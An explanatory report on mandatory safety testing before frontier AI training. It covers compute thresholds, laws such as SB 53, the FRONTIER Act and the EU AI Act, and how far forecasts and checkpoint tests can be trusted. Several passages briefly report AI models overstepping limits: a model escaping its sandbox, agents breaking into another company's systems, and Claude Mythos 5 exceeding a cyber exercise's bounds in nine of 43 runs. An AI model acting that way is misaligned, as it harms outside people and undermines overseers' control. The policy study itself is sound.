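# Mandatory safety testing before frontier AI training: what justifies it and what limits it

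## What a training run is and what can be checked before it starts

Proposals for mandatory safety testing before frontier AI training would require a company to satisfy a regulator that the work was acceptably safe before it began, or to stop along the way for tests. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and only a few companies can afford to build one. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, publicly support some such scheme, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes one in detail. Whether a state may impose the requirement, and how far it may go, is partly a technical question and partly an old one about when governments may use force to prevent harm.

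The case for the requirement depends on five claims: training endangers people outside the company, a test can detect the danger, suing the company after an accident is an inadequate substitute, officials are competent to judge the evidence, and the coercion is proportionate to the risk. Anyone who rejects one of these claims has a reason to oppose the requirement, or at least to want a narrower one. Assessing them requires knowing what happens in a training run, and when.

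### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier AI model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. The strength of each connection is a number called its weight, and together the weights determine how the model responds to what a user types. A training run is the whole computation that sets these weights. An algorithm feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples.

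Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Lawmakers often use the same measure to decide whom a law covers, by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. A familiar threshold is 10^26 FLOP, but it is already a doubtful guide to which models are at the frontier. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press.

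Before a training run, the developer decides how large the network will be, which data to use, and how many chips to run and for how long. The developer also estimates what the model will be able to do. Staff then collect and clean the training data, much of it from the web. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of data greatly affects what a model can do and how it tends to behave, so developers determine part of a model's safety before the run begins.

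Pretraining comes next, and it is often the stage that takes the most computation. The model works through a vast body of text, images or sound and learns to predict it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), describes this as training a compressor, which is mathematically the same as training a predictor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Along the way, engineers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, which they can test before continuing. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

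Later training, or post-training, makes a pretrained model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and an algorithm rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify, such as correct answers in mathematics. Developers typically alternate between these techniques and tests until they are satisfied with the results. Much of a model's ability can come from this stage. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), noted that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that period to post-training and the shift to models that reason step by step. An inspector who examined only the pretraining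 would have judged the two models nearly equal.

Internal use, the developer's own use of a model that it has not released, often begins long before the public hears of the model. Employees use it for programming and research, including research into the next model. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's own researchers. The better of two earlier models scored 54.8%. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outsiders know very little about such systems, and it plans to give independent evaluators, bodies outside the developer that test models or review its risk assessments, access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

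The last stage is release. The developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat window and filters against harmful requests, and then sells access to it or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Later updates usually adjust the existing model without repeating the pretraining.

### Four things that testing before training can mean

Testing a car or a child's toy just before sale is early enough, because the main danger is to the customer. METR, an independent evaluator, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that frontier models are different, because a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, an employee can misuse it, and the model may pursue aims nobody intended, possibly during training. METR points out that a company can end internal use at any time, but if its security is poor, weights it already has can be stolen even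 if it does no further training. The worry is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

Testing at release may come too late, but the central difficulty with testing before training is that there is no model to test yet. Training produces the weights that determine the model's behaviour. *Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm needs a regulator's permission to market a product, or in some cases to develop it, "on the basis of experiments performed upon the product". At the start of a training run there is nothing to experiment on. People who call for testing before training must therefore have some other check in mind, and in practice they have meant four quite different ones.

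A regulator can review the developer's plan and security, which already exist when the run begins. The review can cover the data and the filters on it, the size of the run, the protection against theft, and the circumstances in which staff will halt the work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how developers' duties might grow over time. Companies would at first only notify the government of planned runs. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval in advance, as certain high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches do now. The paper argues that sharing a risk assessment would add no significant burden, because developers assess risks while planning anyway. That is plausible for the paperwork, but waiting for an answer or being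 refused would also burden the developer. The larger weakness of plan review is that it reveals much less about what the model will be able to do than about how careful the developer is.

Developers try to fill that gap by forecasting. They train smaller models by the same method, or take their earlier ones, measure how they improve with scale, and extend the curve to the planned run. The usual measure is pretraining loss, also expressed as perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, as Jared Kaplan of Anthropic writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so it cannot measure what that stage adds. The trend can also change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows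 that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Under checkpoint testing, the developer pauses a training run at agreed points, tests the partly trained model for dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and continues only with permission. This is testing during training rather than before it, but *Certified Safe* includes it, partly to find out how predictable a run's progress is. Pachocki has proposed a similar but voluntary scheme, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki expects transformative abilities to appear as models approach the next levels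 of perplexity, and adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Davidmanheim objects that comparing scores directly would mislead, because Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do and so would look closer to any fixed limit.

Many companies have already promised to test models partway through training and to stop if the results are bad. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers. Nine specify when or how often the developer will run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy goes furthest on safeguards during development, requiring them if a model reaches the level the company calls Critical, regardless of plans for release. These policies are still mainly the companies' own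 rules, which they can revise, although some laws, such as California's SB 53, require large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

The last option is to test the finished model before internal use or before release. This yields the best evidence because evaluators can examine the model itself, and METR regards a test before widespread internal use as the minimum. But training is over by then, so the test cannot prevent misbehaviour during the run, and the weights still exist if the model fails. It counts as testing before training only loosely, because proposals tend to bundle it with the earlier checks.

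The state can make permission depend on these checks at two points. A training gate is a legal condition that a developer must meet before starting or continuing a training run, and a release gate is one it must meet before offering the model to others. Approval regulation combines mandatory testing with a regulator's power to refuse permission. *Certified Safe* proposes both gates, but only for the largest projects. To start a run, a firm would submit details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how the model's capabilities will develop, and verification of the agreed safety and security measures. During the monitored run, the regulator would set the requirements for deployment, and the firm would plan an experiment to meet each one, then carry out those experiments once the model was trained. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) divides the release gate into permission to publish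 the weights and permission to give customers access while the developer keeps the weights private.

Plan review, forecasting and checkpoint testing fit the training gate, and a test of the finished model fits the release gate. Neither gate covers a model that the developer has finished training and uses only internally, unless lawmakers extend one of them. *Certified Safe* treats internal use as a form of deployment that needs permission, and lists firms going ahead without permission among the five main obstacles to its scheme.

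### Coercion, third parties and timing

Companies sometimes hold back voluntarily. For example, Amodei disclosed a delay in Anthropic's training in November 2026, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A gate is coercive, because the state enforces it with penalties whether or not the company agrees. The essay Lotz covered, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), acknowledges both routes when it says that the risk of losing control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". The degree of coercion also varies. A duty to run tests and report the results takes time and money, while a power to refuse permission can end a project.

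Those who defend coercion here usually appeal to third parties, people who bear a risk without taking part in the activity or agreeing to it. An engineer at the company accepted some of the danger along with the job, but someone on another continent did not. Exposing another person to a chance of harm is called risk imposition, whether or not the harm occurs. A developer whose dangerous run ends well by luck has still imposed the risk, and political theorists disagree about whether it has wronged anyone by doing so.

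Testing is an ex ante control, which means it operates before harm occurs. Liability, the duty to compensate people one has injured, is ex post because it operates after harm occurs, although the prospect of paying may make a company careful in advance.

Five families of theory address when the state may coerce one person for the sake of others. Libertarians hold that people have strong rights over their bodies and property, and that the state may use force only to protect those rights. Liberals presume in favour of liberty unless the state shows that a restriction prevents harm to others. Contractualists ask whether anyone affected by a rule would have good grounds to reject it. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, understand freedom as not being at the mercy of another's arbitrary power, so they distrust unchecked companies and officials alike. Consequentialists judge a rule by the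 sum of its benefits and harms to everyone.

### A sample run

A single example with fixed numbers makes it easier to see where these theories disagree. The figures below are all invented and are not estimates of how dangerous training really is, though the price of the run is realistic. *Certified Safe* projected in 2024 that, if trends held, developers would be spending $1 billion on a single model by 2027.

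| Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|
| Assets of the firm | $50 billion |
| Cost of the training run | $1 billion |
| Chance that such a run causes an accident | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of the accident to outsiders | $1 trillion |
| Cost of the test, including the delay | $20 million |
| Share of dangerous runs that the test catches | 80% |
| Share of safe runs that the test wrongly fails | 5% |
| Value lost when the state wrongly stops a safe run | $2 billion |

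On average, one in 10,000 runs of this type would be dangerous, meaning that it would cause the accident if it went ahead. The test would have an 80% chance of catching the dangerous run, and it would also fail about 500 of the 9,999 safe ones. The example assumes that a run that fails the test does not go ahead, and that stopping a dangerous run prevents all of the harm. It also does not specify which of the four checks the test is. This is a considerable simplification, because a review of a plan and an evaluation of a finished model would differ in price and accuracy, and a check after training could not prevent an accident during it.

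## How a legal testing requirement works

A legal testing requirement has five parts: a trigger that determines who must comply, a duty that specifies what they must do, an evaluator who carries out or reviews the test, a verdict on the result, and a sanction for those who fail or never take the test. The yearly inspection that many countries require for older cars has all five. Once a car reaches a certain age, its owner must take it to a licensed garage, which passes or fails it, and the police can fine anyone who drives a car that failed.

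Most frontier AI laws now in force require a developer to explain how it tests its models and to report certain facts, and they penalize failures to report and false statements. They don't require anyone outside the company to decide that a model is safe enough before the company goes ahead. The parts of a law can also apply at different stages, so a company may be covered from the day it starts a training run but have no duties until release.

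### SB 1047 and its duties before training

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with duties that began before training, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a cost of over $100 million. Before starting initial training, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included test procedures and the conditions for a shutdown. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The bill would have prohibited that use or release if the risk was unreasonable.

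Before training, the developer had to send the attorney general a copy of the protocol but did not have to wait for an answer. The developer also judged whether the risk was unreasonable, although the attorney general could dispute that judgement in court. An analysis by the California Assembly describes committee amendments that added third-party audits. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* also created a Board of Frontier Models and required yearly regulations to update the definition of a covered model.

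In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to cover. He argued that targeting the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. That objection looks stronger now than it did in 2024.

### Laws that require disclosure

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the duties that applied before training. It has been in force since January 2026. The threshold is again 10^26 operations, and the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the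 National Law Review. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it.

California's SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures, according to a California Assembly analysis. A large developer must follow its own framework, so the attorney general can sue it for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, and developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

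A company becomes a frontier developer under California's SB 53 as soon as it starts training a frontier model, but hardly any of its duties concern the training run. The law addresses internal use somewhat more, providing for reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services on assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this light approach on the grounds that acting too early could entrench rules that do not work, while waiting could leave the public exposed, so the law first makes companies produce evidence to inform later rules. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure but a weaker one to stop there, and Ziosi and colleagues expect California to strengthen its capacity to assess models.

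New York and Illinois have followed California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster. None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before it trains, uses or releases a model.

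The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies earlier in development than California's law and gives officials more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computation in advance, so the notice can be due before training begins. Providers must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

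A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to lighter evaluations at set points over a model's life, such as after a given amount of training computation. This is close to checkpoint testing, except that the developer chooses the points and doesn't need permission to continue. The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2, 2026. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself after release and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, but these powers don't make its approval a condition of release.

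The firm in the sample run could therefore begin its $1 billion training run under any of these laws without showing anyone a test result. In Europe, it would have to notify the Commission.

### Federal bills and company proposals

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would add licensed evaluators. It uses SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained a model above that threshold, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A very large one has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

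Large developers would publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it, and report every three months on the catastrophic risks of internal use. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, including for internal use, and report at least every six months. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

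An unfavourable report would not by itself stop the developer's work. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrective action, the verifier would have another week to give an opinion on it, and both documents would go to the department. The bill's penalties for very large developers apply to refusing access, missing a report or misleading the department, but not to receiving a poor assessment. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend training, internal use or release by emergency order.

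One clause creates a register of developers, though its wording resembles a requirement for approval before training. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. The statement need only give the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contacts, and it contains nothing about the model or the planned training run. A later Congress could make the clause an approval requirement by adding a risk assessment to the form and giving an official the power to reject filings.

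Penalties matter as much as duties. A firm that cared only about money would skip the sample run's $20 million test if the worst consequence were a single $1 million penalty. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $1 million per violation per day for most breaches, so at the full rate the penalty would cancel out the saving after 20 days. Failing to register costs $10,000 a day, which would take 2,000 days to reach $20 million. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or as much as $100 million for the sample run, but only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to the public.

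The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties of the same type. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. Like every bill in the present Congress, the bill lapses unless it passes before the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. A broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, would block state and local laws on model development for three years. It is still a discussion draft and has not been formally introduced, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). In August 2026, the White House announced its own framework for evaluating frontier models but chose not to publish it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what triggers it or what follows from a bad result.

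Some developers want test results to have stronger consequences than the state laws provide. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering companies that develop models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would examine the models and publish a review of the company's risk report. If the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models, within limits meant to prevent overreach.

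Anthropic's plan does not make training conditional on passing tests, though its risk reports would cover unreleased models in internal use if they were substantially riskier than those on sale. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also concentrates on release. It calls for mandatory government testing before release for the models that define the frontier, and for a discussion of whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities. A ban could affect training, since a developer can hardly be sure of avoiding a banned capability unless it checks for it during training.

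### Permission to train

Legislators seldom propose a true licence to train. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal came close with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Deploying a system without complying would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the prohibition applies to deployment, so a company could finish training a model before any official had examined it. This bill, too, lapses with the present Congress.

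Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* is still the clearest design for requiring approval before training. It has a regulator decide twice, once before large-scale training and again before deployment, because an official can judge precautions before a model exists but can't judge the model until it has been trained. The monitored training run between the two decisions also gives the regulator time to learn what to ask for at the second. The design's weak point is determining which models need approval. Salvador lists filtering out safe models before they enter the process among the main difficulties, because every harmless project that needs two approvals adds cost and takes officials' time away from dangerous ones.

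California may move further towards controls on training than the federal government. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises a state report from November 2026. The report recommended that the state set baseline standards and that independent testing cover all stages of training, development and deployment. It also recommended powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

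Two bills followed on December 7. AB 1, sponsored by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would toughen SB 53 (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). It would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, strengthen enforcement and place "embedded evaluators" with developers (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). An evaluator based inside the company could see a good deal before release, including problems that arise during a training run.

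SB 27 relies less on tests. Large developers would publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing resources among reducing risk, research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would also cap the computation used to build more capable systems. Mowshowitz adds that it would delay the use of new models in AI research, which makes it one of the few proposals to restrict internal use. He also says the state could go on to limit the pace of progress. He supports both bills but would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. All three are at the first stage of the legislative process. The Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's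 new requirements if Congress adopted it as drafted.

### What a threshold of 10^26 misses

Nearly all of these schemes begin with a count of operations. This is practical for a law that applies before training, because developers decide how much computation to buy before they start. The California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions against similar criteria, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold based on a model's abilities would follow the danger more closely, but nobody can measure those abilities before the model is trained.

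Computation no longer tracks capability closely. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not treat them as frontier models. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of its larger models, but outsiders can only guess which those are. One commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) thought that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest lines, had probably exceeded the threshold and that several Opus models had not.

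Covering the developer does not fill the gap, because the main duties apply to each frontier model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company's framework must apply to "each frontier model", and the company must report incidents that involve one. It would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if the model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, however capable the model was. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that reliance on this threshold left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, outside regulation. A developer efficient enough to keep every model below the threshold would have no duties under either scheme.

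The gap also widens as methods improve. If a model takes C operations to train, the threshold is T, and each round of improvement divides the computation needed for the same ability by g, then the computation needed falls to the threshold after log(C/T) / log(g) rounds. Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any notable model. If each round cut the computation needed to a third, a model of equal ability would take about 3.1 × 10^26 operations after one round, 1.04 × 10^26 after two and 3.5 × 10^25 after three, which is below a threshold of 10^26. It would fall below a threshold of 10^25 in the fifth round. Lowering the threshold tenfold is therefore worth doing, but it gains only two rounds and will have to be repeated.

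The FRONTIER Act would require the department to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when it reviewed the compute threshold, but would authorise it only to raise the figure. If better methods made it possible to train dangerous models with 5 × 10^25 operations, the department could not lower the threshold to cover them without a new act of Congress. This limit protects smaller companies from an official who wants to regulate everyone, and cheaper hardware may bring harmless models over a fixed threshold. But the bill does not let the department correct a threshold that is too high. SB 53 is little quicker to adapt, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature must enact.

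Counting later training toward the threshold closes one loophole but creates a timing problem. Suppose a developer plans 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining, then decides to add 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The model crosses the threshold only after the pretraining that the gate was supposed to control is over. Legislators could apply the gate to planned totals and require a new application whenever the plan grows, but the state would then depend on the developer's forecast. Checking the total afterwards is also hard. About half of the notable models in the database that Our World in Data uses have no published figure or estimate for computation, and many of those are the newest leading models, so inspectors would need access to the company's records.

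Legislators can rely more on the size of the company. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. It applies to any organisation that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Money is easier to audit than computing operations, but a test based on revenue alone can miss some developers. A laboratory that spends billions on models for its own research and sells nothing would fall outside the top tier of SB 53 and both upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act, because all of these require revenue. Anthropic's proposal would cover it, because a developer can qualify through either revenue or spending. That is the better rule for a law concerned with training and internal use, because a model can be stolen or escape even if it has no customers.

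McCandlish draws a similar lesson and says regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. A sensible trigger for a training gate would combine a low compute threshold with a spending test, and would let officials add a particular project if they state their reasons. Like every scheme in the table below, it would still miss a dangerous model that a small group trained cheaply.

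| Law or proposal, with status in December 2026 | Trigger | Duty and evaluator | Verdict and sanction | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Safety protocol before training, assessment before use; outside audits | Developer decides; attorney general can sue | Training, internal use, release |
| SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish framework and model reports; no outside evaluator required | No verdict on safety; up to $1 million per violation | Release; internal use through reports |
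| RAISE Act and SB 315 (effective January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar to SB 53; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | No approval needed; fines | Mainly release |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Notify, evaluate and reduce risks; Commission can test | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Notice can precede training; powers mainly over release |
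| FRONTIER Act (pending bill) | 10^26 FLOP, with three tiers | Framework and audits; licensed verifier for the largest | Poor report does not block a model; emergency order can | Training, internal use, release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal (pending bill) | 10^26 FLOP | Department of Energy testing | No deployment without taking part; at least $1 million a day | Release |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | 10^25 FLOP, plus revenue or spending | Tests for four risks; independent evaluator | Agency can seek fines or a ban on deployment | Release; internal use through reports |
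| AB 1 (introduced December 7) | 10^25 FLOP | Embedded evaluators | Stronger enforcement and a shutdown power | Development and release |
| SB 27 (introduced December 7) | Large frontier developers | Monthly verified reports on computation | State can cap computation | Training, internal use |
| *Certified Safe* (proposal) | Largest projects | Plan before training, experiments before deployment | Regulator must approve at both gates | Training, internal use, release |

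## What a test can show about a model that does not yet exist

A compute threshold decides only which training runs a law covers. To justify stopping one of them, the state needs evidence that it is more dangerous than the others, and a test supplies that evidence only if dangerous runs fail it more often than safe ones. Suppose 80% of dangerous runs fail and 5% of safe ones do. A dangerous run is then sixteen times as likely to fail as a safe one. If both figures were 5%, stopping the runs that failed would be no better than stopping one in twenty at random. How well real tests distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones depends largely on how early the testing must be done.

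### Forecasts from smaller models

Before a run begins, the tester has only smaller or older models to go on. Engineers call the curve that they extend from these models to the planned run a scaling law, and for pretraining loss it usually has a simple form:

L = E + A / C^a

Here L is the loss, C is the computation, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the training run was. Engineers estimate E, A and a from the small models.

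Scaling curves predict a model's loss well, but a regulator wants to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's network, and loss is a poor predictor of such abilities. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on attempts to predict task performance from loss and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. It also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

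Part of the trouble is that small models score near zero on hard tasks. If models trained with 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 operations all fail every problem, there is no slope to extend, and the next model might score 0% or 40%. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got round this by giving the models help. They put part of a worked solution in front of each model, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and varied the amount. With enough help even weak models solved some problems, and accuracy rose smoothly with both the help and the size of the model. Leaving out a floor and a ceiling that the researchers added, their curve is:

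accuracy = σ(b₁C + b₂H + b₃)

C is now the logarithm of the training computation or of the model's size, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Setting H to zero gives a prediction of how a larger model will perform without help.

The researchers checked their predictions against models they had left out of the fit. One of these, trained with 10^23 operations, scored 25.9% on a set of school mathematics problems. Their curve, fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth of that computation, predicted the score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Across three benchmarks and several families of models, the researchers' method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

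That is a large improvement, and it corrects an error in the direction that should worry a safety regulator most. Still, half the forecasts missed by more than 4.3 points, and 10^23 operations is a thousandth of the usual legal threshold. The simplest versions of the method also need a correct solution to every problem. Exam questions come with solutions, but to forecast a model's help with a new weapon, the tester might have to write down the information the law is meant to keep out of circulation. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect the method to extend to long tasks that models carry out as agents, which are the source of much of the worry, but they did not test it on such tasks.

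Forecasts for agents have been less accurate. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, first tried six methods on 38 existing models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Typical errors were about 8 to 20 percentage points. Predictions based on a model's release date were more accurate overall than those based on its training computation. This is a problem for deciding whether to allow a training run, because a release date gives a reasonable estimate of how good the best models will be next spring but doesn't indicate whether a particular company's run will produce one of them.

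The recent break in OpenAI's loss trend gives an idea of how far off a forecast based on dates can be. Someone who extended the old trend for six months past February 2026 would have expected loss to fall by 0.011, while the steeper line that Cotra, Denain and their co-author fitted to the later models gives a fall of 0.078.

All these methods forecast what a model will be able to do, not how it will tend to behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might both change suddenly with scale. Forecasts can still help developers decide how much security a project needs before it starts, which is roughly what METR asks for when it urges them to forecast abilities and not to develop models that their precautions cannot handle. But the forecasts are not good enough to show that a particular run will be dangerous.

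### Testing a partly trained model

A checkpoint is better evidence because the tester can examine the model itself, and because any forecast from it does not have to extrapolate as far. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its scores and losses so far in training. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard scaling law. The tests used ordinary benchmarks and openly available models, so the figures do not carry over directly to dangerous abilities in a secret frontier model, but they support stopping to measure during training.

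What a checkpoint test finds depends heavily on the tester's effort. With a simple set of tools, Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of the problems in a software engineering benchmark. The best public set-up known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Both used identical weights and differed only in the surrounding software, instructions and computing time. A developer that wants to pass has a reason to stop at the simpler set-up. A law requiring a test would therefore achieve very little unless it also specified how hard the tester must try, or gave the job to someone who gains nothing from a pass.

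A test of a base model, like a forecast from loss, can miss what later training will add. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses thousands of models to estimate what performance later training could attain from a given amount of pretraining. This kind of estimate suits a regulator, because the highest score that a competent team could plausibly reach from a checkpoint matters more for safety than the checkpoint's own score. The alternative is to keep testing through the later stages, which means more pauses.

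Tests can miss rare misbehaviour by chance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran Claude Mythos 5 through a cybersecurity exercise 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs the model went beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. If each run was an independent trial at that rate, a tester would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong in one run and a 31% chance in five. Even 43 runs without misbehaviour would show only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about 7%, which is weak assurance for a model that will run millions of times.

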